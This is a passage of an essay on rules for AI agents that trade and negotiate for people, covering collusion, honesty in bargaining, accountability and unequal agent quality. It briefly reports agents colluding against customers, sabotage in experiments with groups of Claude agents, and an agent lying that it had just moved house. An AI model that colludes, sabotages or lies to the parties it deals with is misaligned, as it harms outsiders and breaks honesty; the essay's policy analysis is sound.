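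Collusion is another deal at an outsider's expense. If two shops' agents agree not to undercut each other, both shops gain and their customers pay higher prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and coordination failures in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Position* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that people can end up collectively worse off when each side chooses its own agent, and proposes mediators that steer agents towards better outcomes.

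### Rules for agents

Technical standards already let agents reach a service, pay for it and identify themselves. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), no standard yet determines who gets something when many agents compete for it. Developers, marketplaces and governments could all write further rules, and which of them should do so depends on the problem.

Agents that negotiate with one another need a shared rule about honesty. An agent may reasonably not reveal that its user would pay £500, but it is less clear whether it may claim that she won't go above £400. American conduct rules for lawyers generally tolerate this kind of bluff, because people expect it in negotiations, but forbid false statements about important facts. OpenAI's ban on inventing a bereavement to escape an airline fee is consistent with that distinction. A developer that also banned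 bluffing would put its own users at a disadvantage, so a marketplace or legislature is better placed to ban it. Agents also say false things for no strategic reason. During *Project Deal*, one agent blamed a late reply on having just moved house. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Trust, Real-World Impact, Multi-Agent Systems* describes a congress whose participants suggested referee agents to mediate between the parties, and guarantees like those that credit cards offer.

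Outsiders need to know who is responsible for an agent. Riedl and Desai note that agency law also protects the people an agent deals with, who need to know that he has a principal to decide whether to do business. Similarly, the neighbour can't complain about the stag parties without knowing whose agents arranged them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that any liability rule first requires a traceable record of agents' decisions. It also gives a reason to restrict some actions beforehand, since an agent can repeat a mistaken order forty times before anyone checks.

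Gabriel and colleagues' "loyal but not too loyal" assistant would consider the neighbour's sleep without being told to, but the tenant could switch to an agent that doesn't. Krier, like Kirk and colleagues, makes the law the outermost limit on what agents may do. He leaves some dangers, such as engineered pandemics, entirely to the state, because nobody should be able to buy permission to cause one.

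The hardest of these rules to write is one that guarantees everyone a minimum quality of representation. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes between whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run, so giving everyone a free agent would address only the first. Krier proposes basic agents funded by governments or charities, modeled on public defenders, along with vouchers for computing. He would spend generously on health care, education and democratic decisions, but not on parking disputes. Yet the weaker side in the earlier example lost 400 through twenty ordinary deals, and few people would ask for help with any one of them.

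A public agent that raised her weight from 0.3 to 0.45 would bring her total to 900. But the weight depends on how her agent compares with the other side's, so a minimum fixed in 2026 might help her little by 2028. Krier expects the problem to fade as agents get cheaper, just as a billionaire's phone today is no better than anyone else's. A reader on the Cosmos Institute's site replied that agents may differ in intelligence far more than people do.

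Kapoor and colleagues, and others, suggest credentials that would let agents deal only with agents of similar ability. That could work for selling a second-hand bike, which has many possible buyers, but a patient can't swap her insurer for one with a weaker agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) expresses doubt that any remedy will come easily, but adds that agents could reduce the power that platforms now have over their users.

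Another way to protect people with weak agents is to reduce haggling. A marketplace could require sellers to charge everyone the listed price for everyday goods, so that poor negotiators get the same deal as good ones. Where haggling remains, a consumer group could have agents from the free and expensive plans buy the same hundred items, then publish what each one paid.
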